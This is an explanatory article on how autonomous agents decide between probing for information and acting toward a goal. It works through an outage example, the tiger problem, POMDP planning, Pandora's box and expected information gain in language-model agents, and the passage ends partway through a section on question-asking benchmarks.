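# Information gain versus goal progress: how autonomous agents choose between probing and acting

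## Probing, acting and how an agent represents what it does not know

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own steps toward a goal. It rarely has a full view of its surroundings, so before each step it must choose between a *probe* and a *task action*. A probe is meant mainly to learn something, for example by reading a log, asking a question or moving a camera. A task action is meant mainly to change the world toward the goal. Both use up time, money or a limited allowance of steps. The agent may do the wrong thing if it acts too soon, but it wastes these resources on facts it doesn't need if it probes for too long.

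### Where the choice comes up

Computer operations are a common case, because the symptoms of an outage usually fit several causes. On 18 November 2025, engineers at the internet company Cloudflare first thought a huge denial-of-service attack was causing the failures. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the actual cause was a data file that had doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that used it. The engineers fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version of the file, which nobody would have tried while they still believed they were under attack.

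Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, gives a smaller example of the same kind of uncertainty. An application cannot reach its database, either because the network between them has failed or because the database is refusing connections. Logging in with the application's own credentials can rule out a refusal, and pinging the database server may rule out a network failure, depending on the firewall. In a major outage, however, the chapter tells engineers to first get the system working as well as it can, for instance by sending traffic to a healthy cluster, and only then probe for the cause.

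*AOI* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair system made up of three language-model agents. One coordinates, one may only read, and one may make changes after saving a checkpoint it can return to. At each point the system has to choose whether to observe, probe, execute a repair or wait. The agents' roles are strictly separated because a wrong repair can do more damage than a late one.

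Doctors choose between probing and acting with every patient. A doctor who suspects tuberculosis can treat without testing, test first, or do neither (*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or model starts with a few sentences about the patient and, at each turn, can ask questions, order tests, or commit to one final diagnosis. Each test has a price, and each round of questions counts as a $300 visit. Experienced physicians diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $2,963. OpenAI's o3 got 78.6% right but spent an average of $7,850. The researchers then had o3 follow a procedure that required it to rank its hypotheses, look for tests that would distinguish them, and reject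 expensive tests that would reveal little. With this procedure, o3 got 79.9% right at an average cost of $2,397. Only visits and tests counted toward the cost, so the whole saving came from a different choice of questions and tests.

A robot has to locate an object before it can grasp it. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave a language model direct control of a robot arm. In one simulated episode, the task was to put seven cubes and blocks in a bin, and the only camera was on the gripper. The agent first raised the gripper to 0.62 metres for an overview, then shifted it 0.20 metres and found a missing yellow block. Its measurements from that height were poor, so it moved down to look more closely at the nearest cube. It then measured the angle of the cube's faces as −51.6° instead of 69.9°, and changed the angle of its grip to avoid hitting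 the block beside it. None of these movements brought a cube nearer the bin. In another episode, without depth readings or camera calibration, the agent spent the first 16 of its 44 model calls working out where things were before it grasped anything.

How much an agent should probe before acting depends on the task. *When to Make a Decision* (da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues, 2026), a design proposal without experiments so far, uses the example of a robot told to "collect all the mugs in the room". Two mugs are in plain view, but a vase blocks the view of part of the table, and a closet is closed. The robot may fail the task if it delivers the two mugs immediately, but inspecting every corner wastes time. It could also probe by asking the user.

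### An outage with two possible causes

A small example with fixed numbers makes the rest of the subject easier to follow. An online service is down. The cause is either a bad configuration (A), with probability 0.6, or a failed database (B), with probability 0.4. The right repair has a value of 100 and the wrong one has a value of −50. The episode ends with the first repair, right or wrong.

Before the repair, the agent may read one log once, at a cost of 5. The log indicates the true cause with probability 0.8 and the other cause with probability 0.2. A second probe shows which of eight replicas (copies of the service's data) wrote last. All eight are equally likely, and the answer has no bearing on the repair.

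| Step | If the cause is A (0.6) | If the cause is B (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the configuration | +100, episode ends | −50, episode ends |
| Repair the database | −50, episode ends | +100, episode ends |
| Read the log (once, cost 5) | names A with probability 0.8, B with 0.2 | names B with probability 0.8, A with 0.2 |
| Look up the last replica to write | one of eight, 1/8 each | one of eight, 1/8 each |

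A similar, well-known example is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) use to explain their methods in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. An agent stands before two doors. Opening one earns a reward of 10, and opening the other, which has a tiger behind it, brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Unlike the log, listening can be used repeatedly, and the problem starts over after the agent opens a door.

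### Belief, utility and entropy

The *hidden state* is everything in the world that is relevant to the model but that the agent cannot see directly. In the outage, it consists of the cause (2 possibilities) and the last replica to write (8 possibilities), so there are 2 × 8 = 16 possible states.

A *belief* is the agent's probability distribution over those states. At the start, "bad configuration, replica 3" has probability 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.075, and "failed database, replica 3" has 0.05. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the agent needs more than the most likely state, because it also has to take account of how unsure it is. A bad configuration is the best guess at a probability of either 0.6 or 0.99, but a further check makes more sense at 0.6. They also note that a correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's past steps and observations that bears on the current state,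 so the agent can choose its next action from the belief alone, without storing its history.

Working agents often represent what they don't know with something simpler than a probability distribution. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) models a language-model agent that stores a single value for each fact it tracks, such as whether a tool is available. A probe overwrites that value with the true one. The agent may report how confident it is in a value, but the stored belief is not a distribution.

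*Bayes' rule* gives the new belief after an observation: multiply each state's old probability by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescale so that the results sum to 1. Suppose the log names A. Then

P(A | log names A) = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.857.

If the log points to B instead, the probability of B rises from 0.4 to 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.727. The agent is less sure in that case because the log conflicts with its earlier belief.

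That calculation assumes that the state stays put while the agent looks. When a step can also change the state, the update needs one more ingredient. Write b(s) for the old probability of state s, T(s, a, s′) for the probability that step a turns s into s′, and O(s′, a, o) for the probability of observing o after step a has led to s′. The new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b).

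The sum carries the old belief forward through the change, the factor O weighs it by the evidence, and the denominator does the rescaling.

*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, with its drawbacks already subtracted. An agent that is unsure of the outcome compares steps by *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely the agent believes each one is. Repairing the configuration at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, and repairing the database at once has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10.

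A *policy* is a rule that assigns a step to every belief the agent might reach. "Read the log, then make whichever repair it indicates" is a policy. If we ignore the replicas and exclude random choices, the outage has six policies. In two of them, the agent makes a repair immediately. In the other four, it reads the log first, and the policy assigns one of the two repairs to each of the log's two possible readings.

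The *horizon* is the number of steps the agent has. In Song and Cai's model it is fixed, and every probe uses one step without advancing the task. With a horizon of ten, three probes leave seven steps for the work. Song and Cai measure the share of stored facts that are correct at the end separately from success at the task, since an agent can raise the first by using steps it needed for the second. In the outage, an agent that uses each probe at most once finishes after three steps.

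*Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ in bits; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has 0. The agent's belief about the cause of the outage, at 0.6 and 0.4, has an entropy of 0.971 bits, which falls to 0.592 if the log indicates A. Its belief about which of the eight replicas wrote last has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so about three quarters of its initial uncertainty is about something that doesn't affect the repair.

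### Steps that inform and act at once

A *pure probe*, such as listening for the tiger or reading the log, leaves the state as it was and returns an observation that depends on the state. A *pure task action* changes the state or collects the payoff, and returns no information that the agent can still use. The repairs in the outage are pure task actions, since the episode is over by the time their result reveals the cause.

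Most real steps fall between the two. Kaelbling and colleagues model every step the same way, with a cost or reward, an effect on the state and a distribution over observations, any of which may be trivial. Their example is a row of four squares with the goal in the third. The agent recognises the goal when it gets there, but the other three squares look the same. It starts with probability 1/3 on each of those three and moves east, which succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west. If there is no square in that direction, it stays put. When the first move doesn't reach the goal, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second move east that also misses the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. Although the agent moved only to reach the goal, it has also learned that it is probably in square 4.

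Robots often gain information through physical action. In experiments by Bagherieh and colleagues, a robot arm pushed objects aside to find a target hidden behind them. Another time, something blocked the arm's reach toward a shelf, and the agent inferred that there was a beam none of its cameras could see. In an example from da Silva Barros and colleagues, a robot is asked to bring the empty boxes. It would find out whether a box is empty by lifting it, which is also the first part of carrying it. Engineers do something similar when they "treat" a faulty system, Google's term for making a controlled change and observing the result.

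The label therefore depends on what a step is for. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) uses the cognitive science terms *epistemic* and *pragmatic* action for roughly what this vocabulary calls probes and task actions. Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube is pragmatic, while turning the whole cube over to see the back is epistemic. But an agent's record of tool calls does not show why it made them. An engineer runs the same command to restart a server whether the aim is to fix it or to see if the error returns. Liu and colleagues want the record to include the pending decision and the change in evidence that the agent expected.

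They also treat steps such as sorting data or redrawing it to show a pattern as epistemic, although these bring in no new observations. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from such steps because its beliefs would already reflect all its data. A language model or a person often does gain from them, so the mathematics of belief leaves out part of how real agents prepare to decide.

Pure probes are also somewhat idealised. Google warns that detailed logging can slow down a system that is being investigated for slowness. Questioning another agent may change how it behaves. In the outage example, the log costs 5 and has no side effects.

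### One score for both kinds of step

Many designs score every available step and take the one with the highest score. A common version, the weighted-sum rule, adds the information a step should bring to the progress it should make, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The scheduler of Bai and colleagues likewise combines the value of further evidence with expected progress toward repair. This approach is attractive because the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Full planning would require working through every possible sequence of steps and findings, and the number of sequences grows very fast.

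There are two reasons to doubt that this can work in general. First, information and progress are measured in different units. Entropy is in bits, while the repairs have utilities of 100 or −50, and the definitions don't fix how much utility a bit should count for, or whether a bit about the replicas should count for as much as a bit about the cause. Second, reading the log repairs nothing itself, and helps only if the agent then chooses a better repair than it would have otherwise. That choice comes at least one step later, and possibly more if the agent runs several probes in a row, so a score computed now has to include the value of a later choice. Can a single score that looks one step ahead do this well enough to schedule probes and task actions together, and if so, under what conditions?

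## The exact solution: planning over beliefs

In principle, an agent can work out exactly when to probe. It calculates the utility it can expect from every belief it might come to hold, assuming it makes the best choice at each later step, and then takes the step with the highest expected total. This is seldom feasible for large problems, but small ones can be solved completely, and their solutions give a standard for judging one-step scores.

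### From hidden states to beliefs

The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of steps, a set of possible observations, and three functions. T and O are the transition and observation probabilities from the belief update, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking step a in state s, with costs as negative rewards. Many versions also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. In the outage, γ is 1.

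If the agent could see the state, this would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and a policy would assign a step to each state. When the state is hidden, Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into two parts. A state estimator updates the belief with Bayes' rule, and a policy chooses a step based on the belief. They point out that if a robot in an office building reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, and could go round in circles.

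The agent always knows its own belief, so the belief can serve as the state. This turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs and whose available steps are unchanged. The reward for step a at belief b is the average Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). After step a, the agent observes o with probability P(o | a, b), and Bayes' rule then determines the next belief, b_{a,o}. An optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the POMDP.

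Kaelbling and colleagues point out that if the agent's model and updates are correct, its belief matches the real chances of each state, so the average reward over that belief is the reward it should expect. The agent is therefore not rewarded just for believing that it is in a good state, although it may look that way. An overconfident agent loses this guarantee, and its plan may be far from optimal.

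### The Bellman equation has no exploration term

Let Vₙ(b) be the most utility that the agent can expect from belief b with n steps left, and let V₀ be zero. Then

Vₙ(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | a, b) Vₙ₋₁(b_{a,o}) ].

This is the Bellman equation. The first sum is the immediate reward, and the second is the average value of the beliefs the agent may hold afterwards. To solve the equation, one starts with a single step left and works backwards.

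The equation has no term that rewards a fall in entropy. A pure probe's immediate reward, the first term, is usually negative, and the second term can make up for it only if different observations lead the agent to choose differently later. Kaelbling and colleagues show why geometrically. The value of any fixed plan is a straight-line function of the belief, because it is an average over states. Vₙ is the highest of these lines at each point, so its graph is made of straight pieces and bends upwards. The beliefs that could follow a pure probe always average out to the belief before it. Their average value therefore equals the value without probing if they all lie on one straight piece, and is higher if they lie on different pieces.

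### The outage, solved

With one step left, the agent can only repair. If p is the probability of a bad configuration, repairing the configuration is worth 150p − 50 and repairing the database is worth 100 − 150p. At p = 0.6 these give the 40 and 10 found earlier.

The log names A with probability 0.56, which raises p to 0.857. Repairing the configuration is then worth about 78.6. With probability 0.44 the log names B, p falls to 0.273, and repairing the database is worth about 59.1. The average is

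0.56 × 78.6 + 0.44 × 59.1 = 44 + 26 = 70,

which leaves 65 after the log's cost of 5. The agent should therefore read the log. The difference between 65 and 40 is the log's net value of information.

All six policies from the earlier count can now have a value:

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Repair the configuration now | 40 |
| Repair the database now | 10 |
| Read the log, then make the repair it indicates | 65 |
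| Read the log, then repair the configuration in any case | 35 |
| Read the log, then repair the database in any case | 5 |
| Read the log, then make the repair it does not indicate | −25 |

The last four policies use the same probe, and the agent learns the same amount from it under each. Their values differ by up to 90 because the agent uses the answer differently.

The best choice also depends on how sure the agent is at the start. Following the log is worth 65 at any p, since the log is right 80% of the time whatever the cause. Repairing the configuration at once is worth more than 65 if p is above 0.767, and repairing the database at once is worth more than 65 if p is below 0.233. Between these limits, the agent should read the log. For example, an agent that starts 80% sure the configuration is bad should repair it immediately, for an expected value of 70.

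Looking up which replica wrote last leaves p at 0.6 whatever the answer. The lookup carries no penalty in this example, so an agent that does it before reading the log still expects 65. Any penalty would lower that expectation by the same amount.

### The tiger: how long to keep listening

The tiger problem shows how long an agent should keep probing, unlike the outage, where the log can be read only once. The agent can listen repeatedly, and each listen reduces its reward by 1 and is 85% accurate.

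With one step left and no idea where the tiger is, opening a door brings 10 or −100 with equal probability, an average of −45. Listening brings −1, so the agent should listen even though it will never use what it hears. It should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. With two steps left, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should listen whatever it believes. The tiger moves to a random door after each opening, so an agent that opened a door now would have no idea where the tiger is on its last step. If it listens first, it can open a door on the last step if it is sure enough. The agent should also listen whatever it believes with three steps left, but with four or more, the best policy opens a door immediately for some beliefs.

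When the problem goes on indefinitely, the solution becomes a simple rule. The agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door. A sound from the left and a sound from the right cancel out in Bayes' rule, so the agent can keep a small counter instead of calculating probabilities. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a lead of five sounds.

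The reason for stopping at two becomes clear from the payoffs. The following figures ignore discounting and start from an even belief:

| Lead before opening | Average number of listens | Chance of the right door | Average gain per opening | Average gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 85.0% | −7.50 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 97.0% | 3.99 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 99.5% | 5.16 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 5.70 | 99.9% | 4.19 | 0.63 |

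An agent that faces the tiger only once, with no time limit, should wait for a lead of three. When a new pair of doors follows each opening, extra listening also delays the next reward, and a lead of two earns more per step. The right amount of probing therefore depends on what else the agent could do with its time, as well as on the penalties for probing and for mistakes.

### When the agent doesn't know how its steps work

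So far the agent has known all the probabilities in its model. In 1960 the control engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied the harder case, in which a controller doesn't fully know how its system behaves, and called it *dual control*. The controller has to steer the system well now and also experiment with it to steer it better later. Similarly, the driver of an unfamiliar car may brake a little harder than necessary early in the trip to find out how the car responds. Feldbaum showed that working backwards from the last step gives the optimal mixture in principle, though the calculation is often impractical.

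The modern *Bayes-adaptive* version treats the unknown probabilities as part of the hidden state. An agent that doesn't know how often a restart fixes a certain service can hold a belief about that frequency and update it after each restart, and the Bellman equation then applies as before. The simplest case is a coin with an unknown chance of heads. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the agent's belief about the coin with two numbers, a and b. The agent expects heads with probability a/(a + b), and adds 1 to a after heads or to b after tails. Starting from a = b = 1, it expects heads with probability 1/2, which rises to 2/3 after one head. If heads earns a reward, each flip is both a task action and a probe, and the equation accounts for both without separating them.

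### Why agents rarely compute it

Exact planning is hard because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. A plan has to give an action for every sequence of observations. The tiger problem has only three actions and two observations, but it has 27 different two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Most of them are useless. Only five of the 27 two-step plans are best for some belief, and good algorithms discard the others early. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues reported in 1998 that their exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

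Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty altogether. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finite-horizon planning with partly observed states is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. When the agent can see the state, planning takes only polynomial time. Even after unlimited computation beforehand, an agent most likely can't carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while acting.

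Without a fixed horizon, the problem can be unsolvable. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. They also proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy for an infinite-horizon POMDP beats a given value, with or without discounting. Discounting does make it possible to approximate the true value as closely as one likes by planning over a long enough finite horizon, because rewards in the distant future hardly count.

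Choosing probes can be hard even when they leave the world unchanged. Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, found efficient exact methods for chains of related variables, such as one sensor's readings over time. For polytrees, which are networks without loops, choosing the best set of observations is NP^PP-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are much harder than NP-complete ones. A simpler network has one hidden cause and several otherwise independent symptoms, like an outage that shows up in many different logs. Even calculating the value of a given set of observations in this network is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem. Ten logs with two possible readings each have 1,024 combinations of readings, and every further log doubles the number.

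All of these results concern the worst case. Unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong, no efficient method can solve every problem exactly. A particular agent's problem may still be easy, and the outage problem took only a few lines to solve.

### Where one number per option is enough

For some problems, however, a simple score gives the exact solution. The best known is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as several coins that pay for heads. It had a reputation for being unsolvable. Scully and Terenin retell a story about a well-known researcher who, when asked what he would say if someone had solved it, replied that it wasn't the kind of problem that could be solved.

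The solution, due to the statistician John Gittins, compares each option with a guaranteed payment. If an agent has only one coin and can stop at any time to collect a fixed sum, the coin's *Gittins index* is the sum at which stopping and continuing to flip are equally good. Always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal if the options are independent and each one changes only when the agent chooses it. A coin that the agent has hardly tried has an index above its average payoff, because the agent can keep flipping it if it does well and drop it if it does badly. An optimal agent may still permanently abandon the better coin.

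The economist Martin Weitzman published a similar rule in 1979 for a problem that he called Pandora's box. There are several closed boxes with independent random prizes. The agent knows the distribution of prizes in each box and pays a cost cᵢ to open box i and see its prize vᵢ. It can keep only one prize, and only from a box that it has opened. The *reservation value* Gᵢ of a box is the solution of

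E[max(vᵢ − Gᵢ, 0)] = cᵢ.

Each box i has a reservation value Gᵢ. If the agent already had a prize worth Gᵢ, the expected improvement from opening the box would equal the cost of opening it. Weitzman's rule is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and to stop when the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation value of every closed box.

Scully and Terenin give an example in which the agent already has a prize of 10. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Each costs 1 to open. The reservation value G of box 1 solves ½(14 − G) = 1, so it is 12. For box 2, ⅕(18 − G) = 1 gives 13. The agent should therefore open box 2 first.

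A rule that looks only one step ahead would choose box 1. Opening it and then stopping has an expected gain of ½ × 4 − 1 = 1, compared with ⅕ × 8 − 1 = 0.6 for box 2. But the agent can open the second box if the first is empty. Starting with box 1 is then worth 11.3 in total, and starting with box 2 is worth 11.4. An agent that starts with box 1 stops when it finds 14, so one time in ten it misses an 18 in the other box, which lowers its expected total by 0.4. Starting with box 2 avoids this loss but leads to a second opening more often, which lowers the expected total by 0.3. The difference is small here, though Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other examples.

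Weitzman's rule also has the form of a one-step score, since it gives each box a number and picks the box with the highest. It succeeds because the number already accounts for later choices. This works even if inspection has two stages, such as a quick look at a label and then the longer task of fully opening the box. A simple score may therefore still work when an agent needs several probes in a row.

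The outage doesn't meet Weitzman's conditions. The two repairs are not independent, since one is right exactly when the other is wrong, and the agent can make either repair without reading the log. When options are dependent, the index rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, though it can still be a good guide. Scully and Terenin reproduce experiments on *Bayesian optimisation*, the search for the best input to a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate. Its options are dependent because each evaluation also gives information about nearby inputs, yet an index rule matched or beat most of the alternatives. Being able to act without inspecting causes a different problem.

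### What changes when the agent may skip the inspection

In Weitzman's problem, the agent must open a box before taking it, so it decides only which box to open next and when to stop. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) also allows the agent to take a box unopened, which introduces the choice between probing and acting.

With a single box, the solution needs a second number. The *backup value* Bᵢ solves

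E[max(Bᵢ − vᵢ, 0)] = cᵢ.

The left side is the loss that the agent would avoid, on average, by finding out that the box is worse than a fallback worth Bᵢ. If the agent's fallback is below the backup value, it should take the box unopened. If the fallback lies between the backup value and the reservation value, it should open the box first. If the fallback is higher still, it should ignore the box. Inspection pays only in the middle range, where the result has a good chance of changing the choice. (When inspection is so expensive that the middle range disappears, the agent never inspects.)

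Doval's example is a student who has offers from two schools and can visit each at a cost of 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Not going to school is worth 0. The reservation values are 4 for A and 2.5 for B, so Weitzman's rule sends the student to A first. The expected results, with the best choices after the first visit, are these:

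| First step | Visits compulsory | Visits optional |
|---|---|---|
| Visit A | 2.5625 | 2.5625 |
| Visit B | 2.5 | 2.625 |
| Accept A without a visit | not allowed | 2.5 |

When visits are optional, it is best to visit B first. If B turns out to be worth 0, the student will choose A whatever a visit would show, so they can skip that visit and save the 0.25. This happens half the time, which adds 0.125 to the value of starting with B. Making visits optional adds nothing to the value of starting with A, because the student has already visited A and B is too risky to accept unseen.

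No other ranking fixed in advance would repair the rule. Doval adds a third school, C, worth 10 with probability 0.05, 1.5 with probability 17/60 and 0 otherwise. The student should visit C first and stop if it is worth 10. If it is worth 1.5, the best order is A and then B, but if it is worth 0, B should come before A. A single school also shows that no index can work. With a fallback of 1, the student should accept A unseen, but with a fallback of 3, the student should visit it before deciding. Indices for "visit A" and "accept A", each calculated from A alone, would rank the two actions in the same order in both cases.

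This version is also hard to solve. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) proved that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard, so an efficient exact rule is unlikely to exist. However, *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2022) showed that some optimal policy uses only two inspection orders, both fixed beforehand, and switches from one to the other at most once. Both papers give polynomial-time methods that can get as close to the optimum as desired, but a smaller permitted error requires more computation.

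Weitzman's rule is also still optimal in part of the problem. Doval proved that once the agent's best prize so far is at least as high as every remaining backup value, the agent gains nothing from the option of taking a box unopened and can follow Weitzman's rule from then on. An earlier paper, also titled *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, by Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), considered simple policies that fix in advance which boxes the agent will inspect before taking. Even outside this region, the best of these policies always achieves at least 63% of the optimal value, and at least 80% when there are only two boxes.

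## Expected information gain

Exact planning gives no separate reward for information, but it is usually too slow. Many agents instead score each probe by how much they expect it to reduce their uncertainty. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 for comparing scientific experiments. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose the questions a language model asks.

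### Two ways to calculate it

Write s for the hidden state, o for the observation that a probe returns, and H for entropy. The expected information gain is the agent's entropy now minus its average entropy after the probe:

EIG = H(s) − Σₒ P(o) H(s | o).

In the outage, the belief about the cause has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The log names A with probability 0.56, which leaves 0.592 bits, and names B with probability 0.44, which leaves 0.845. The gain from reading it is therefore

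0.971 − (0.56 × 0.592 + 0.44 × 0.845) = 0.971 − 0.703 = 0.268 bits.

This quantity is the *mutual information* between the state and the observation. Mutual information is symmetric, so the agent can also calculate it from the observation's side:

EIG = H(o) − Σₛ P(s) H(o | s).

Here H(o) measures how unpredictable the observation is, and the sum measures the noise, which is how unpredictable the observation would remain if the agent knew the state. The log's reading has an entropy of 0.990 bits, of which 0.722 are noise because the log is wrong 20% of the time. The difference is again 0.268 bits. This observation form is often easier to use, since a probe usually has only a few possible results and the agent doesn't need to work out a new belief for each.

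The expected gain is never negative, although a single observation can leave the agent less sure. If the agent starts 80% sure of a bad configuration and finds the database named in the log, its belief falls to 50% and its entropy rises from 0.722 bits to 1. Reading the log still gains 0.18 bits on average.

The irrelevant replica lookup has no noise, so it removes all 3 bits of uncertainty about which replica wrote last, eleven times the gain from the log. An agent that simply maximised information gain would look up the replica first. Counting only information about the cause would reduce the lookup's score to zero, but this also has a drawback.

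### What greedy selection guarantees

A greedy agent repeatedly adds the probe with the highest gain, given the probes already chosen. This works well when probes have diminishing returns. In the tiger problem, the first listen gains 0.39 bits, the second gains 0.21 on average, and the third 0.14. The general property is called *submodularity*, which means that a probe adds at least as much information to a small set of probes as to any larger set that contains the small one.

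Krause and Guestrin (2005), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, applied an older theorem about submodular scores to information gain. If a score is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when a probe is added, greedy selection of L probes achieves at least

1 − (1 − 1/L)ᴸ

of the best score that any L probes could achieve. That is 75% for two probes and 70% for three, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as L grows. Krause and Guestrin also proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better constant share unless P = NP. If probes have different costs, an agent can keep the 63% guarantee by trying every affordable set of three probes as a starting point and then adding probes by gain per unit of cost. This takes much more computation.

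For information gain, the theorem requires the observations to be independent once the state is known. Logs whose random errors are independent of each other meet this condition. Krause and Guestrin also give a case where diminishing returns fail, equivalent to checking whether two servers run the same software version. Suppose each runs the old or the new version with equal probability. Checking one server gives no information about whether they match, because the chance of a match is still 1/2, but checking both gives one bit. Probes like these are complementary, and a greedy agent assigns no value to making the first one.

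Whether the guarantee holds here depends on what the agent counts as the hidden state. If the hidden state is both versions, each check yields 1 bit and the theorem applies, but if it is only whether the versions match, neither check yields any information on its own. So an agent that counts only the relevant information avoids wasting effort on the replicas but may lose the 63% guarantee.

The theorem also applies only to a set of probes chosen in advance, whereas most agents choose each probe after seeing earlier answers. It guarantees a share of the possible information, not of the possible utility. By this measure, the replica lookup is the best single probe in the outage.

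### Estimating the gain without an exact model

Both formulas need the probability of every state and of every observation in each state, which working agents seldom have. An agent that has a probabilistic model but no simple formula can sample from the model instead. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) used this method to find which of six system prompts gave the most accurate answers to science questions. The program kept a probability distribution over each prompt's accuracy, drew 600 sets of accuracies, and recorded the share of sets in which each prompt was most accurate. The entropy of those shares measured the uncertainty about the best prompt. To score another trial of a prompt, the program repeated the calculation as if the trial had succeeded and as if it had failed, and averaged the results.

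Choudhury and colleagues had to build the probabilistic model itself out of a language model. In their version of Twenty Questions, the language model proposes a varied batch of possible answers, such as famous people. The program removes duplicates and any person who conflicts with earlier replies, and gives the rest equal probability. The language model then suggests questions and supplies the probability of each reply for each person. The observation form of the formula turns these into scores. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a person already known to be male and born in the 20th century:

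| Question | Entropy of the reply | Noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The reply about metal is almost as hard to predict as the one about Europe, but it would be nearly as hard to predict even if the agent knew who the person was. Across the models and subjects tested, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over just prompting the model for questions.

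The estimated information gain depends heavily on how the program forms its belief. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o often suggested people whom earlier replies had ruled out, and became confident too soon, especially in long conversations. Overconfidence makes further questions look less useful than they are, because little entropy remains in the belief. The two formulas can also give different results, because a language model implies different joint probabilities when it picks a person and then a reply than when it picks the reply first. In a consistent probabilistic model, the order makes no difference.

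*Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) directly estimates the fall in entropy for an agent that looks for objects in simulated homes. The agent keeps written guesses about the household, such as "mugs often appear near the sink", and a probability for each location. Before the agent checks a location, a language model simulates what it might see there, revises the guesses and converts them into new probabilities. The agent scores the location by the average fall in entropy across these simulations. In the ALFWorld household simulator, it succeeded more often than strong alternatives while using between a half and a fifth as many tokens. But because a language model also generates the simulated observations, mistaken assumptions about the household can distort both the agent's beliefs and its estimates of information gain.

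Sampling adds its own errors, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate may be picking one that was overestimated. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, measured the resulting loss in a regression problem with ten design variables. An ordinary optimiser fell short of the best design by 10.5% on average. A method that chose designs at random, strongly favouring those with high estimates, fell short by 2.5%.

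### Question-asking against a known optimum

Dutta and colleagues built a benchmark, *Optimal Question Asking*, in which the belief and the best strategy are both known exactly. A program picks a hidden item at random from a table, and the agent asks for the value of one attribute at a time. Replies are always true, so every item still consistent with them is equally likely. If C is the set of remaining items, the entropy is log₂|C|. Because replies have no noise, the most informative yes/no question splits C most evenly.

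The strategy that needs the fewest questions on average comes from working backwards through the possible sets, much as in the Bellman equation:

Cost(C) = min over questions of [1 + (|C_yes|/|C|) Cost(C_yes) + (|C_no|/|C|) Cost(C_no)].

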